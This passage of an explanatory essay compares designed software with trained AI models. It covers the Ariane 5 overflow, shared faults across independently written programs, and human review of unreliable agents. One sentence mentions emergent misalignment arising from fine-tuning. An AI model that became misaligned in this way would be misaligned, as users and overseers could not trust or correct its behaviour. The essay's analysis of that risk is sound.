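Designed software also fails on unfamiliar inputs. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The new rocket had a higher horizontal speed, which produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. Programs written separately can also share mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program on a million cases each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

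Designed software has a clearer advantage after a failure, when people need to find the cause. Investigators traced the Ariane failure to a single conversion between number formats and published their explanation within two months. Researchers who study emergent misalignment can inspect a model's internal activity before and after the fine-tuning, but more than a year after Betley's paper they were still working out why the effect is so uneven.

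How much unreliability matters depends on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its suggestions, but would be unacceptable if it worked alone. By that standard, programmers can already rely on a model's originally unplanned ability to write code, as long as they check the code, but an airline should be slower to let a model issue refunds by itself.
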